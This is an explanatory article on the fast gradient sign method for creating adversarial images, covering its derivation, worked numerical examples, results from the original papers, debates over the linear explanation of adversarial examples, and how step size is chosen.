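# The fast gradient sign method: how it works, why it is untargeted, and how well filters remove its noise

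## Adversarial examples and the terms needed to describe them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a technique for altering a picture so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, mislabels it while a person still sees the same thing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy of Google published it in December 2014, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Its main attraction is speed, since it needs only one short calculation per picture. Published results conflict on how easily an ordinary image filter can undo the alteration, and a few terms are needed to understand why.

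### Images as lists of numbers

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels. Each pixel is one number for brightness in a greyscale picture, or three numbers for red, green and blue in a colour picture. With the usual 8 bits per number, the values run from 0 (off) to 255 (full on). Papers commonly use either this scale or a scale from 0 to 1, obtained by dividing by 255. A change of 8 on the longer scale is about 0.03 on the shorter one.

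Reading the grid row by row turns the picture into one long list, and the length of that list matters for FGSM because the method changes nearly every entry. Most of the experiments use three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images in ten classes at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per image (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet has more than 14 million photographs, and most researchers use the selection of 1,000 categories from its annual recognition contest. A classifier that takes ImageNet photographs in colour at 224 by 224 pixels receives 150,528 numbers for each.

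### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier takes the list of numbers and returns one score for each category. The category with the highest score becomes the label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, follow standard practice in calling these scores logits and turning them into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

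Suppose a classifier with three categories gives a picture of a cat the scores 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". Raising *e* to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each of these by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier has done on this picture. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, so here the loss is 0.41. If a change to the picture swapped the first two scores, the probability of "cat" would fall to 0.24, the loss would rise to 1.41, and the classifier would label the picture "dog".

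However, the loss can rise without changing the label. If an alteration left the cat score at 2 and raised both rival scores to 1.5, the loss would nearly double, to 0.79, but the label would still be "cat". The attack succeeds only when a rival's score exceeds the correct one.

### The gradient with respect to the image

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns pictures into scores, to lower the loss while the pictures stay fixed. Training uses the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight that shows how fast the loss rises or falls as that weight changes.

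An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and calculates how the loss changes with each number in the picture. These rates of change make up the input gradient. Suppose a picture has three pixels with the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and its input gradient is (3, −2, 0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Brightening the second by the same amount lowers the loss by about 0.02, so an attacker would darken it to raise the loss. Brightening the third raises the loss by only about 0.005. These estimates assume that the loss changes linearly near the picture, and they become less accurate as the changes to the pixels get larger.

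In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) had already computed gradients with respect to the input image a year before FGSM, to see which pixels a network relied on when it recognised an object. They used the gradient of one category's score rather than of the loss, but the procedure is the same and requires a single pass of backpropagation.

Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back towards the picture, one layer at a time. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is that category's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct category, so in the cat example the slopes are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the loss therefore means lowering the "cat" score and raising the others, "dog" most of all. Each layer then converts the slopes for its outputs into slopes for its inputs, until the pass reaches the pixels. One backward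 pass yields all 150,528 slopes for a photograph, whereas nudging each number separately would take 150,528 runs of the classifier.

### What counts as an adversarial example

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that is designed to make a model err but resembles a valid input to a human. The perturbation, or noise, is the difference between the altered picture and the original. The term "noise" is customary but slightly misleading, because the perturbation need not be random.

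An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its weights, and can run backpropagation on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit pictures and see the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for everything in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. FGSM is a white-box method because it requires the input gradient. An attacker without white-box access can still train a substitute model, compute the gradient there, and try the resulting picture on the target model.

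NIST gives the usual reason for assuming white-box access, which is that it tests a system against the worst case. Even with this access, an attacker may know every weight of a classifier but not know that a filter is placed in front of it.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

A program cannot check whether an altered input resembles a valid one to a human, so researchers instead measure the distance between the original and altered inputs, each represented as a list of numbers. Three such distances, called norms, are in general use. The count norm (L0) is the number of pixels that differ. The Euclidean norm (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm (L∞) is the largest change to any single value.

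Here are two perturbations of the three-pixel picture above.

| Change to the three pixels | Count norm | Euclidean norm | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10, −0.10, +0.10 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 0, +0.15, 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The change to one pixel is the smaller of the two by count and by Euclidean norm, but the larger by maximum norm. Calling a perturbation small therefore means little without naming the norm. The gap between the norms widens with the size of the picture. If every one of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph moves by 0.01, a change few people would notice, the maximum norm is 0.01 but the Euclidean norm is about 3.9. Changing 15 of those numbers from 0 to 1 also gives a Euclidean norm of about 3.9.

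FGSM limits its changes using the maximum norm, which lets any number of pixel values change, each by up to a fixed amount. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this choice by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. Real classifiers can be nearly that fragile. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a well-known ImageNet network, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also acknowledge that no norm measures human perception perfectly.

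### The slow method of 2013

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST traces adversarial examples for simple spam filters to 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and made the subject famous. NIST notes that Biggio and colleagues independently arrived at a gradient-based attack the same year.

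They began from an assumption that most people in the field would have shared, namely that a tiny change to a picture cannot change what the picture shows, and so should not change the label either. To test it they chose a picture and a wrong label, and looked for the perturbation with the smallest Euclidean norm that would make the network give that label, while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. For a deep network this problem is too hard to solve exactly. They therefore minimised a sum of two terms:

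*c* × (size of the perturbation) + (loss of the altered picture, measured against the wrong label)

Lowering the second term makes the network more confident in the wrong label. The constant *c* sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If it is too high, the perturbation stays tiny and the label does not change; if it is too low, the label changes but the picture is distorted more than necessary. The search therefore had to try different values of *c* and run a new minimisation for each. It used L-BFGS (the limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno method), a general-purpose routine that takes many steps, computes new gradients as it goes, and uses the recent ones to estimate how the slope is changing.

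"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a way to alter pictures slightly so that a network mislabels them. The method worked on every picture tested, in every network. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled all the altered ImageNet photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, which is less than two steps on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values.

A comparison with random noise shows that adversarial perturbations cause errors because of their direction, far more than their size. One of the paper's MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test digits. Adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (a Euclidean norm of about 1.6 over the 784 pixels) reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random Gaussian noise of 0.1 per pixel, although larger, caused no errors on the same network,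 and even noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of only 5%.

The examples also fooled networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits in half and trained networks on each half. Perturbations made for one network produced 26.2% errors on a differently built network trained on the same half, but only 5.9% on a network trained on the other half. When they enlarged the perturbations to 0.1 per pixel, those figures rose to 98% and 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. Because of this effect, called transferability, a black-box attacker may succeed with examples made on a substitute model.

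Adversarial examples have remained a problem since the networks of 2013. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) examines them in vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, and NIST still describes defence against them as a challenge that needs more research.

### Why a fast method was wanted

One defense is to train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on MNIST by mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training set. The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

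Generating adversarial examples by optimisation was too slow for use in training. The weights change throughout training, so earlier examples become outdated, and each new one requires a full optimisation. Osadchy, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues (2017), in *No Bot Expects the DeepCAPTCHA!*, later timed both methods on one desktop machine. The optimisation method took 3.83 seconds on average for an MNIST digit and 120.94 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, even with a cap on the number of iterations. FGSM took 0.0677 and 0.33 seconds. At those rates, a single pass over the 1.2 million training photographs of the ImageNet contest would take about 4.6 years by optimisation and 4.6 days by FGSM. Better hardware shortens both times, but FGSM is more than 300 times faster on these photographs, so only FGSM is practical inside a training loop.

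Goodfellow and colleagues presented FGSM for this purpose. It computes the input gradient once and moves each pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. They did not design it to find the smallest perturbation that works or to make perturbations that survive later image processing.

### The claim that the noise is easy to filter

Osadchy and colleagues wanted to build a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from automated programs, out of adversarial images showing objects that people would recognise but a program would not. They needed to know whether FGSM images still fool a classifier after such processing, because the scheme fails if the program can remove the adversarial noise first. When they ran FGSM images through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the window around it, the classifier recovered the correct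 label often enough for them to reject plain FGSM as a basis for the test.

They attributed the result to the small step that FGSM takes away from the correct label. They wrote that the noise is very small in magnitude, depends little on the source image, and looks similar to salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a scattered minority of pixels fully black or white. In their view, these properties are why the median filter and other standard filters succeed. The later sections test that explanation and the broader claim that FGSM noise is easy to remove.

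## How the perturbation is computed in one step

The attacker wants the perturbation that raises the loss most while changing no pixel value by more than a fixed step size, ε (epsilon). The attacker can't solve this problem exactly because a deep network's loss is too irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with a straight-line approximation, and a single short formula solves that simpler problem exactly.

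### From the loss to the sign of the gradient

Call the picture *x*, its input gradient *g* and the perturbation *η*. Each is a list of *n* numbers, one for each pixel value. Close to *x*, the loss *J* is approximately linear:

*J*(*x* + *η*) ≈ *J*(*x*) + *g*₁*η*₁ + *g*₂*η*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*η*ₙ

The attacker cannot change the first term. The second term is the dot product of the gradient and the perturbation, which the attacker wants to make as large as possible while keeping every *η*ᵢ between −ε and +ε.

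Each *η*ᵢ appears in only one product, and the limit on one pixel does not depend on the changes to the others, so the attacker can settle each pixel separately. Where *g*ᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the pixel adds ε|*g*ᵢ| to the loss. (Where *g*ᵢ is exactly zero, the pixel makes no difference, and the usual sign function leaves it alone.) Putting the pixels back together gives

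*η* = ε × sign(*g*)

and a gain in loss of about ε × (|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + … + |*g*ₙ|).

The three-pixel picture from earlier had the gradient (3, −2, 0.5). With ε = 0.01, the perturbation is (+0.01, −0.01, +0.01), and the estimated gain is 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.055. The third pixel contributes only a sixth as much as the first but moves just as far, because the maximum-norm limit applies to each pixel separately and moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

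A limit on the Euclidean norm applies to all the pixels together, so a larger change to a pixel with a shallow slope leaves less room to change pixels with steeper slopes. For a given Euclidean length *r*, the dot product is largest when the perturbation points the same way as the gradient. The best perturbation is therefore the gradient rescaled to length *r*, and the gain is *r* times the gradient's length. The sign perturbation above has a Euclidean length of 0.0173. Rescaling the gradient to that length gives (+0.0143, −0.0095, +0.0024) and a larger gain, 0.063, but it changes the first pixel by more than 0.01, so it isn't allowed under the per-pixel limit, where the sign perturbation is still the best.

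*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives both answers from the rule that the gain equals the size of the attack times the "dual norm" of the gradient. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of absolute values, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. If the limit applied to the sum of the absolute changes, the largest gain would come from putting the entire allowed change into the steepest pixel.

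FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because it measures perturbations by the maximum norm. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call that norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice, since people notice how many pixels change as well as how much each one changes. They used the rescaled gradient instead of its sign in their own experiments.

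### The steps of the algorithm

1. Run the classifier on the picture and compute the loss against the correct label.
2. Run one pass of backpropagation to get the input gradient.
3. Replace every entry of the gradient by its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
4. Multiply by ε and add the result to the picture.
5. Clip every value to the valid range, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

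The formula in the 2014 paper stops at step 4, which can produce brightness values that an image file cannot store. If ε is 0.25, the three-pixel picture (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.45, 0.25, 1.15). Clipping cuts the last value to 1, so the third pixel moves by only 0.10. Each pixel still moves as far as ε and the brightness range allow in the direction that raises the approximate loss, so the clipped picture raises that loss as much as possible within both limits.

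Clipping shrinks the perturbation on some images, so some pixels change by less than ε. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, for example, and a background pixel at 0 stays at 0 when its gradient sign is negative.

### A worked example with four pixels

The method is easiest to follow on logistic regression, the simplest classifier for the purpose. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds the products and a constant to get a score. If the score is above zero, it chooses the first of two labels, and if the score is below zero, it chooses the second. The probability of the first label is 1/(1 + *e*^(−score)).

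For example, a classifier with the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4) and the constant 0.14 gives the picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) a score of 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.3. It therefore chooses the first label, with a probability of 0.574. This example assumes that label is correct.

The loss rises as the score falls, so the signs of the loss gradient are the opposite of the weights' signs (−, +, −, +). With ε = 0.25, the attack produces the picture (0.35, 0.65, 0.25, 0.55), and no value needs clipping. The score falls by 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.35, to −0.05. The probability of the correct label drops to 0.488, and the classifier switches to the other label.

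The label flipped because the attack pushed the score by more than the margin, which is how far the correct label's score lies above its nearest rival's. The margin here was 0.3, because the rival's score is effectively zero, and the push was 0.35. The push-to-margin ratio was therefore 1.17, above the threshold of 1 at which the label flips. With ε = 0.2, the push would have been 0.28 and the ratio 0.93, so the label would not have changed.

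For logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the same maximum-norm limit raises the loss more. This holds even though the loss is curved, rising by 0.164 in the example while the straight-line estimate is 0.149. The loss depends on the picture only through the score, which is linear in the pixels, so the perturbation that lowers the score most also raises the loss most. FGSM has no such guarantee for a deep network, because the network's gradient can change direction between the original picture and the altered one.

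### Why the number of pixels matters

An attacker who ignored the gradient and moved each of the four pixels up or down by 0.25 at random would get one of 16 combinations of signs, and only the FGSM combination flips the label. The next most damaging combination moves the pixel with the 0.2 weight the wrong way and lowers the score by only 0.25, which is less than the margin.

The sign step's advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixels. Suppose all *n* weights have the same size, *m*. With the sign step, every pixel moves the score by ε*m* in the same direction, for a total of ε*mn*. With random noise, a coin toss sets each pixel's direction, so most of the effects cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of ε*m*√*n*. The sign step is therefore √*n* times as strong as typical random noise, even though both change every pixel by exactly ε.

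| Input | Pixel values (*n*) | Advantage of the sign step (√*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| The four-pixel picture | 4 | 2 |
| MNIST digit | 784 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 55 |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 388 |

On an MNIST digit, the effect of random noise on the loss would have to be 14 standard deviations from its average to reach half that of the sign step. This is why Szegedy and colleagues saw almost no errors when they added random noise larger than their adversarial perturbations.

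The attacker's advantage is the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length. It is largest, at √*n*, when the weights are all equal in size. If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, it is about 80% of √*n*, or 22 for MNIST and 310 for the photograph. If a single weight dominates, the advantage disappears, because only one pixel matters and random noise has an even chance of moving it in the right direction.

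The same square root appears when noise is measured by its Euclidean norm. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) shows that a linear classifier can withstand random noise larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √*n*. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who can choose the best direction only within a random subspace of *k* dimensions. The perturbation then has to be about √(*n*/*k*) times as long as the smallest one overall. With 1% of the dimensions, it has to be about ten times as long, which may still be too faint to notice in a complex photograph. An attacker can therefore use a direction that is only partly aligned with the gradient.

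The cancelling also makes training on random noise a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums) on digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel. It misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise. A network trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε misclassified 90.4%.

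### The results of 2014

The best-known adversarial example comes from the paper that introduced FGSM. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one gradient-sign step with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two versions look identical. GoogLeNet labelled the perturbation alone "nematode", not "gibbon", with only 8.2% confidence.

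One photograph shows only that the attack can work. Goodfellow and colleagues also ran it over whole test sets:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence in the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (one linear layer) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
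| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | not given |

The logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. It is the only case in the table where the attack is provably the strongest possible for a perturbation of its size.

These step sizes are far larger than the one in the panda picture. A step of 0.25 changes an MNIST pixel by a quarter of its range, and the noise is plainly visible. The paper argues that a classifier should tolerate changes of that size because each MNIST pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 step of 0.1 applies to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the brightness range.

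Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a fast method so that they could train networks on adversarial images, and FGSM worked for this purpose. They trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images, which they recomputed as the weights changed. Its error on ordinary MNIST test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network and a different stopping rule, the error on these digits averaged 0.782% over five runs. The error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network was still badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% on the images it misclassified.

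In logistic regression, the worst perturbation always lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every margin. Training would treat the four-pixel picture as if its score were −0.05, and would keep adjusting the weights until the perturbation could no longer make the model misclassify it. Once the margins are large, the subtraction hardly affects the loss.

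### The linear explanation

FGSM takes one step along a straight line and usually succeeds. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, as researchers had suspected. Szegedy and colleagues had compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers yet lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. If adversarial examples sat in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images in this way, finding one should take a careful search.

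"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) therefore attributes the vulnerability to the opposite property, that networks are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Even networks built from curved sigmoid units are tuned to operate mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve. If the whole network responds to small changes roughly as one weighted sum would, the arithmetic of the previous sections applies to it, and thousands of tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score.

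Several experiments in the paper support this view. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε for a picture of a 4, the ten scores of a maxout network changed in long straight segments, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. This pattern is hard to reconcile with wrong labels occurring only in tiny pockets, though it comes from a single picture. They also tried radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond strongly only near particular points and so are far from linear. A shallow one misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and attempts to train deeper versions ended in high training error.

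The explanation also accounts for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If networks trained on the same task all learn something close to the same linear classifier, a perturbation aligned with one set of weights will be roughly aligned with the others. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a maxout network and tested them on two other classifiers. When the maxout network and the classifier being compared with it both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time for the linear softmax classifier and 54.3% of the time for the RBF network.

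"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also ruled out two rival explanations, at least in their simple forms. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging twelve maxout networks should cancel them out, but the average still misclassified 91.1% of FGSM digits. A model trained to capture what real digits look like, as well as to tell them apart, misclassified 97.5%.

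### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin first disputed the argument from dimension. The push grows with the number of pixels, but if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score it has to overcome grows too, and the ratio between them stays the same. They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. They used the digits at their usual 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200, which is 51 times as many pixels. The error rate was 2.7% at both sizes. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the digits required perturbations with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. That is an average change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra pixels did not make the classifier easier to attack.

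Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got a different result from a similar experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not depend on size, but networks trained on larger pictures were more vulnerable, and the sum of the absolute gradient values grew in proportion to √*n*.

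One explanation for the square root is the way engineers set a network's initial weights. They make the weights smaller as the number of inputs *n* grows, in proportion to 1/√*n*, to keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. The total push from *n* pixels is then about *n* × 1/√*n* = √*n*. The 2014 paper predicted growth in proportion to *n* because it held the average weight fixed.

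Regularisation, meaning any pressure in training that discourages extreme solutions, can help reconcile the two experiments. Training against adversarial examples is one form of it, and when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained their networks more heavily this way, the effect of picture size shrank and finally vanished. Tanay and Griffin's SVM was also strongly regularised, and they note that less regularisation would have given a lower error rate. Having many pixels thus lets an attacker add up many small changes, but training determines how much this helps the attack.

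Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every picture is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half. Following its gradient from a picture in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, and by the time the label has firmly changed, a person would agree with it. Linearity and 10,000 pixels are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. The weights must also depend on something that people do not see or do not care about.

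That condition matters for the 2014 evidence. The perturbation that fools logistic regression on 3s and 7s is easy to see, and Tanay and Griffin show that it resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The perturbation that fools GoogLeNet is faint, fine-grained and doesn't resemble anything. In their view, a linear model's failure on visible, meaningful noise does little to explain why a deep network fails on noise that is neither.

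Their own explanation is boundary tilting. Real pictures vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction in which the pictures barely vary without changing many labels, but the tilt brings the boundary close to every picture. In one of their calculations, where the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the labels. When they weakened the regularisation of their SVM on MNIST, the angle between its weights and the difference between the two average digits grew from 5% to 92% of a right angle, and the perturbations became small and noise-like, much as they are for GoogLeNet. They suspected that adversarial examples in deep networks are likewise a symptom of overfitting, meaning that the network has fitted chance features of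 its training data.

A tilted boundary is still flat, though, so this account mostly adds to the linear explanation by describing which weights make a linear classifier fragile.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave strong evidence against overfitting as the general cause of adversarial examples. They chose a new label for each CIFAR-10 training picture and perturbed the picture slightly until a standard network gave it that label. They then trained a fresh network on the perturbed pictures with the new labels. To a person, these pictures look mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". Yet when the new labels were random, the fresh network classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. When every picture in a class was instead given the same wrong label, so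 that the visible content consistently matched the wrong label, the network still reached 43.7%.

The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that correlate with the classes even in pictures the network has never seen. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, meaning features that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Overfitting could not produce this result, because chance patterns in the training set do not carry over to new pictures.

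Ilyas and colleagues also consider local linearity an insufficient explanation, because some adversarial examples violate it and less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. But non-robust features explain why a network gives weight to patterns that people cannot see, while linearity explains why one gradient is enough to exploit them all together. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, likewise judge that non-robust features do not in themselves rule out approximate linearity.

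Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example either, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit these features, and a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures from these examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

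Two papers from 2025 examine superposition as a possible cause of networks' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so the concepts overlap and a perturbation aimed at one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues) shows in artificial settings that superposition alone is enough to create the vulnerability, and presents this as a complement to existing explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis) suggests that superposition may be the primary cause. In the small models it studied, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, it showed only the second effect,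 so the evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability in full-sized networks is still incomplete. The paper also says that the field has no consensus on the mechanism.

### What the later proofs and measurements support

The narrower claim, that one step along the gradient is enough, has held up well. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved it for a class of networks with random weights, as networks have before training, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). Montanari and Wu removed the restrictions on the network's width and extended the result to more layers. They also showed that the network only has to be close to linear along the gradient, the direction in which the attack moves, rather than in every direction around the picture.

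Image classifiers are usually convolutional, and Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the proof to random networks of that kind. Their networks choose between two labels by the sign of a single output. The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output is no further than some constant *a* from zero.
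- The gradient has a Euclidean length of at least some constant *C*.
- Within a distance of 2*a*/*C* from the picture, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3.

The slope is therefore at least 2*C*/3 everywhere on a straight path of that length along the gradient. Following the path to its end moves the output by at least 2*a*/*C* × 2*C*/3 = 4*a*/3, which is more than *a*, so the sign flips. The push exceeds the margin because the gradient's direction barely changes along the path.

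The perturbation this requires is tiny. For typical pictures, its Euclidean length is on the order of the picture's length divided by √*n*, or roughly the value of one typical pixel. If that value is 0.5 and the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of a colour photograph, each number changes by about 0.0013, up to a constant factor. Daniely and Mehalel note that this length is essentially the smallest possible.

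These theorems are about the rescaled gradient, not its sign, but the difference is small. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient of a random two-layer network looks much like a list of independent draws from a bell curve. By the 80% figure above, a sign step should give about four fifths of the push of a rescaled gradient step of the same Euclidean length.

The assumption of random weights is a more serious limitation, because attacks target trained networks. The convolutional proof also excludes ReLU, though it covers smooth variants, and assumes a fixed number of layers whose width does not grow too much from one to the next.

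For trained networks the evidence is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with different defences at different strengths, then attacked them with an iterative method that recomputes the gradient after every small step. The average size of a network's gradient predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever defence was used. Training against one-step attacks also gave much the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training against iterative ones. We would expect both results if the linear term accounts for most of an attack's effect. However, the attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, a fiftieth of the step in the 2014 MNIST experiments, so the results support the linear approximation only close to the original picture.

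## How large the step should be, and where one step falls short

FGSM uses a straight-line approximation that is reliable only near the original picture, so the result depends on the step size, ε, which sets how far the attack moves. The attacker has to choose ε before seeing whether the label changes.

### Units and usual values

Papers give ε on a brightness scale of either 0 to 1 or 0 to 255. Authors often write it as a fraction, such as 8/255 (about 0.031), to show the number of brightness levels. A number without its scale is ambiguous, because a step of 0.3 is about 77 levels on the 0-to-1 scale but less than one level on the 0-to-255 scale.

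Many networks also rescale the pixel values before the first layer. The panda example's step of 0.007 would be nearly two brightness levels on the 0 to 1 scale, but Goodfellow and colleagues explain that it corresponds to a single 8-bit level after GoogLeNet's conversion. Converting to the range from −1 to 1, for instance, would double the size of a level to 2/255, or 0.0078.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives 4/255 as the usual step for ImageNet photographs and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. MNIST experiments use far larger steps, typically 0.25 or 0.3, because people can still read the digits, as the 2014 paper explained.

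FGSM moves every one of the *n* values by ε, so the perturbation has a Euclidean length of ε√*n*. Clipping can only shorten it.

| Images | Values (*n*) | Step size | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.25 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 picture | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| 224 by 224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| The same photograph, one brightness level | 150,528 | 1/255 | 1.5 |

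At the usual settings, the perturbation of a photograph has more than three times the Euclidean length of the perturbation of a CIFAR-10 picture, although each pixel value changes by only half as much.

### The push-to-margin ratio

An attack flips the label when its push-to-margin ratio exceeds 1, as the four-pixel example showed. With more than two labels, each incorrect label has its own ratio, and the push is how much the attack narrows the gap between that label and the correct one. The attack succeeds if the largest ratio exceeds 1, and that ratio may belong to a label that started further behind than another.

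As long as the straight-line approximation holds, the push grows in proportion to ε. For the four-pixel picture, the ratio reaches 1 at ε = 0.214. The earlier step of 0.25 was therefore only just large enough, while a step of 0.5 would give a ratio of 2.33, far more than necessary.

FGSM changes every picture by the full amount allowed, whether the margin is wide or narrow, so it often pushes the picture well past the boundary. The 2013 optimisation method instead looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, as do DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two later methods that measure size by the Euclidean norm. When such an attack succeeds, it stops just across the boundary, with a ratio barely above 1.

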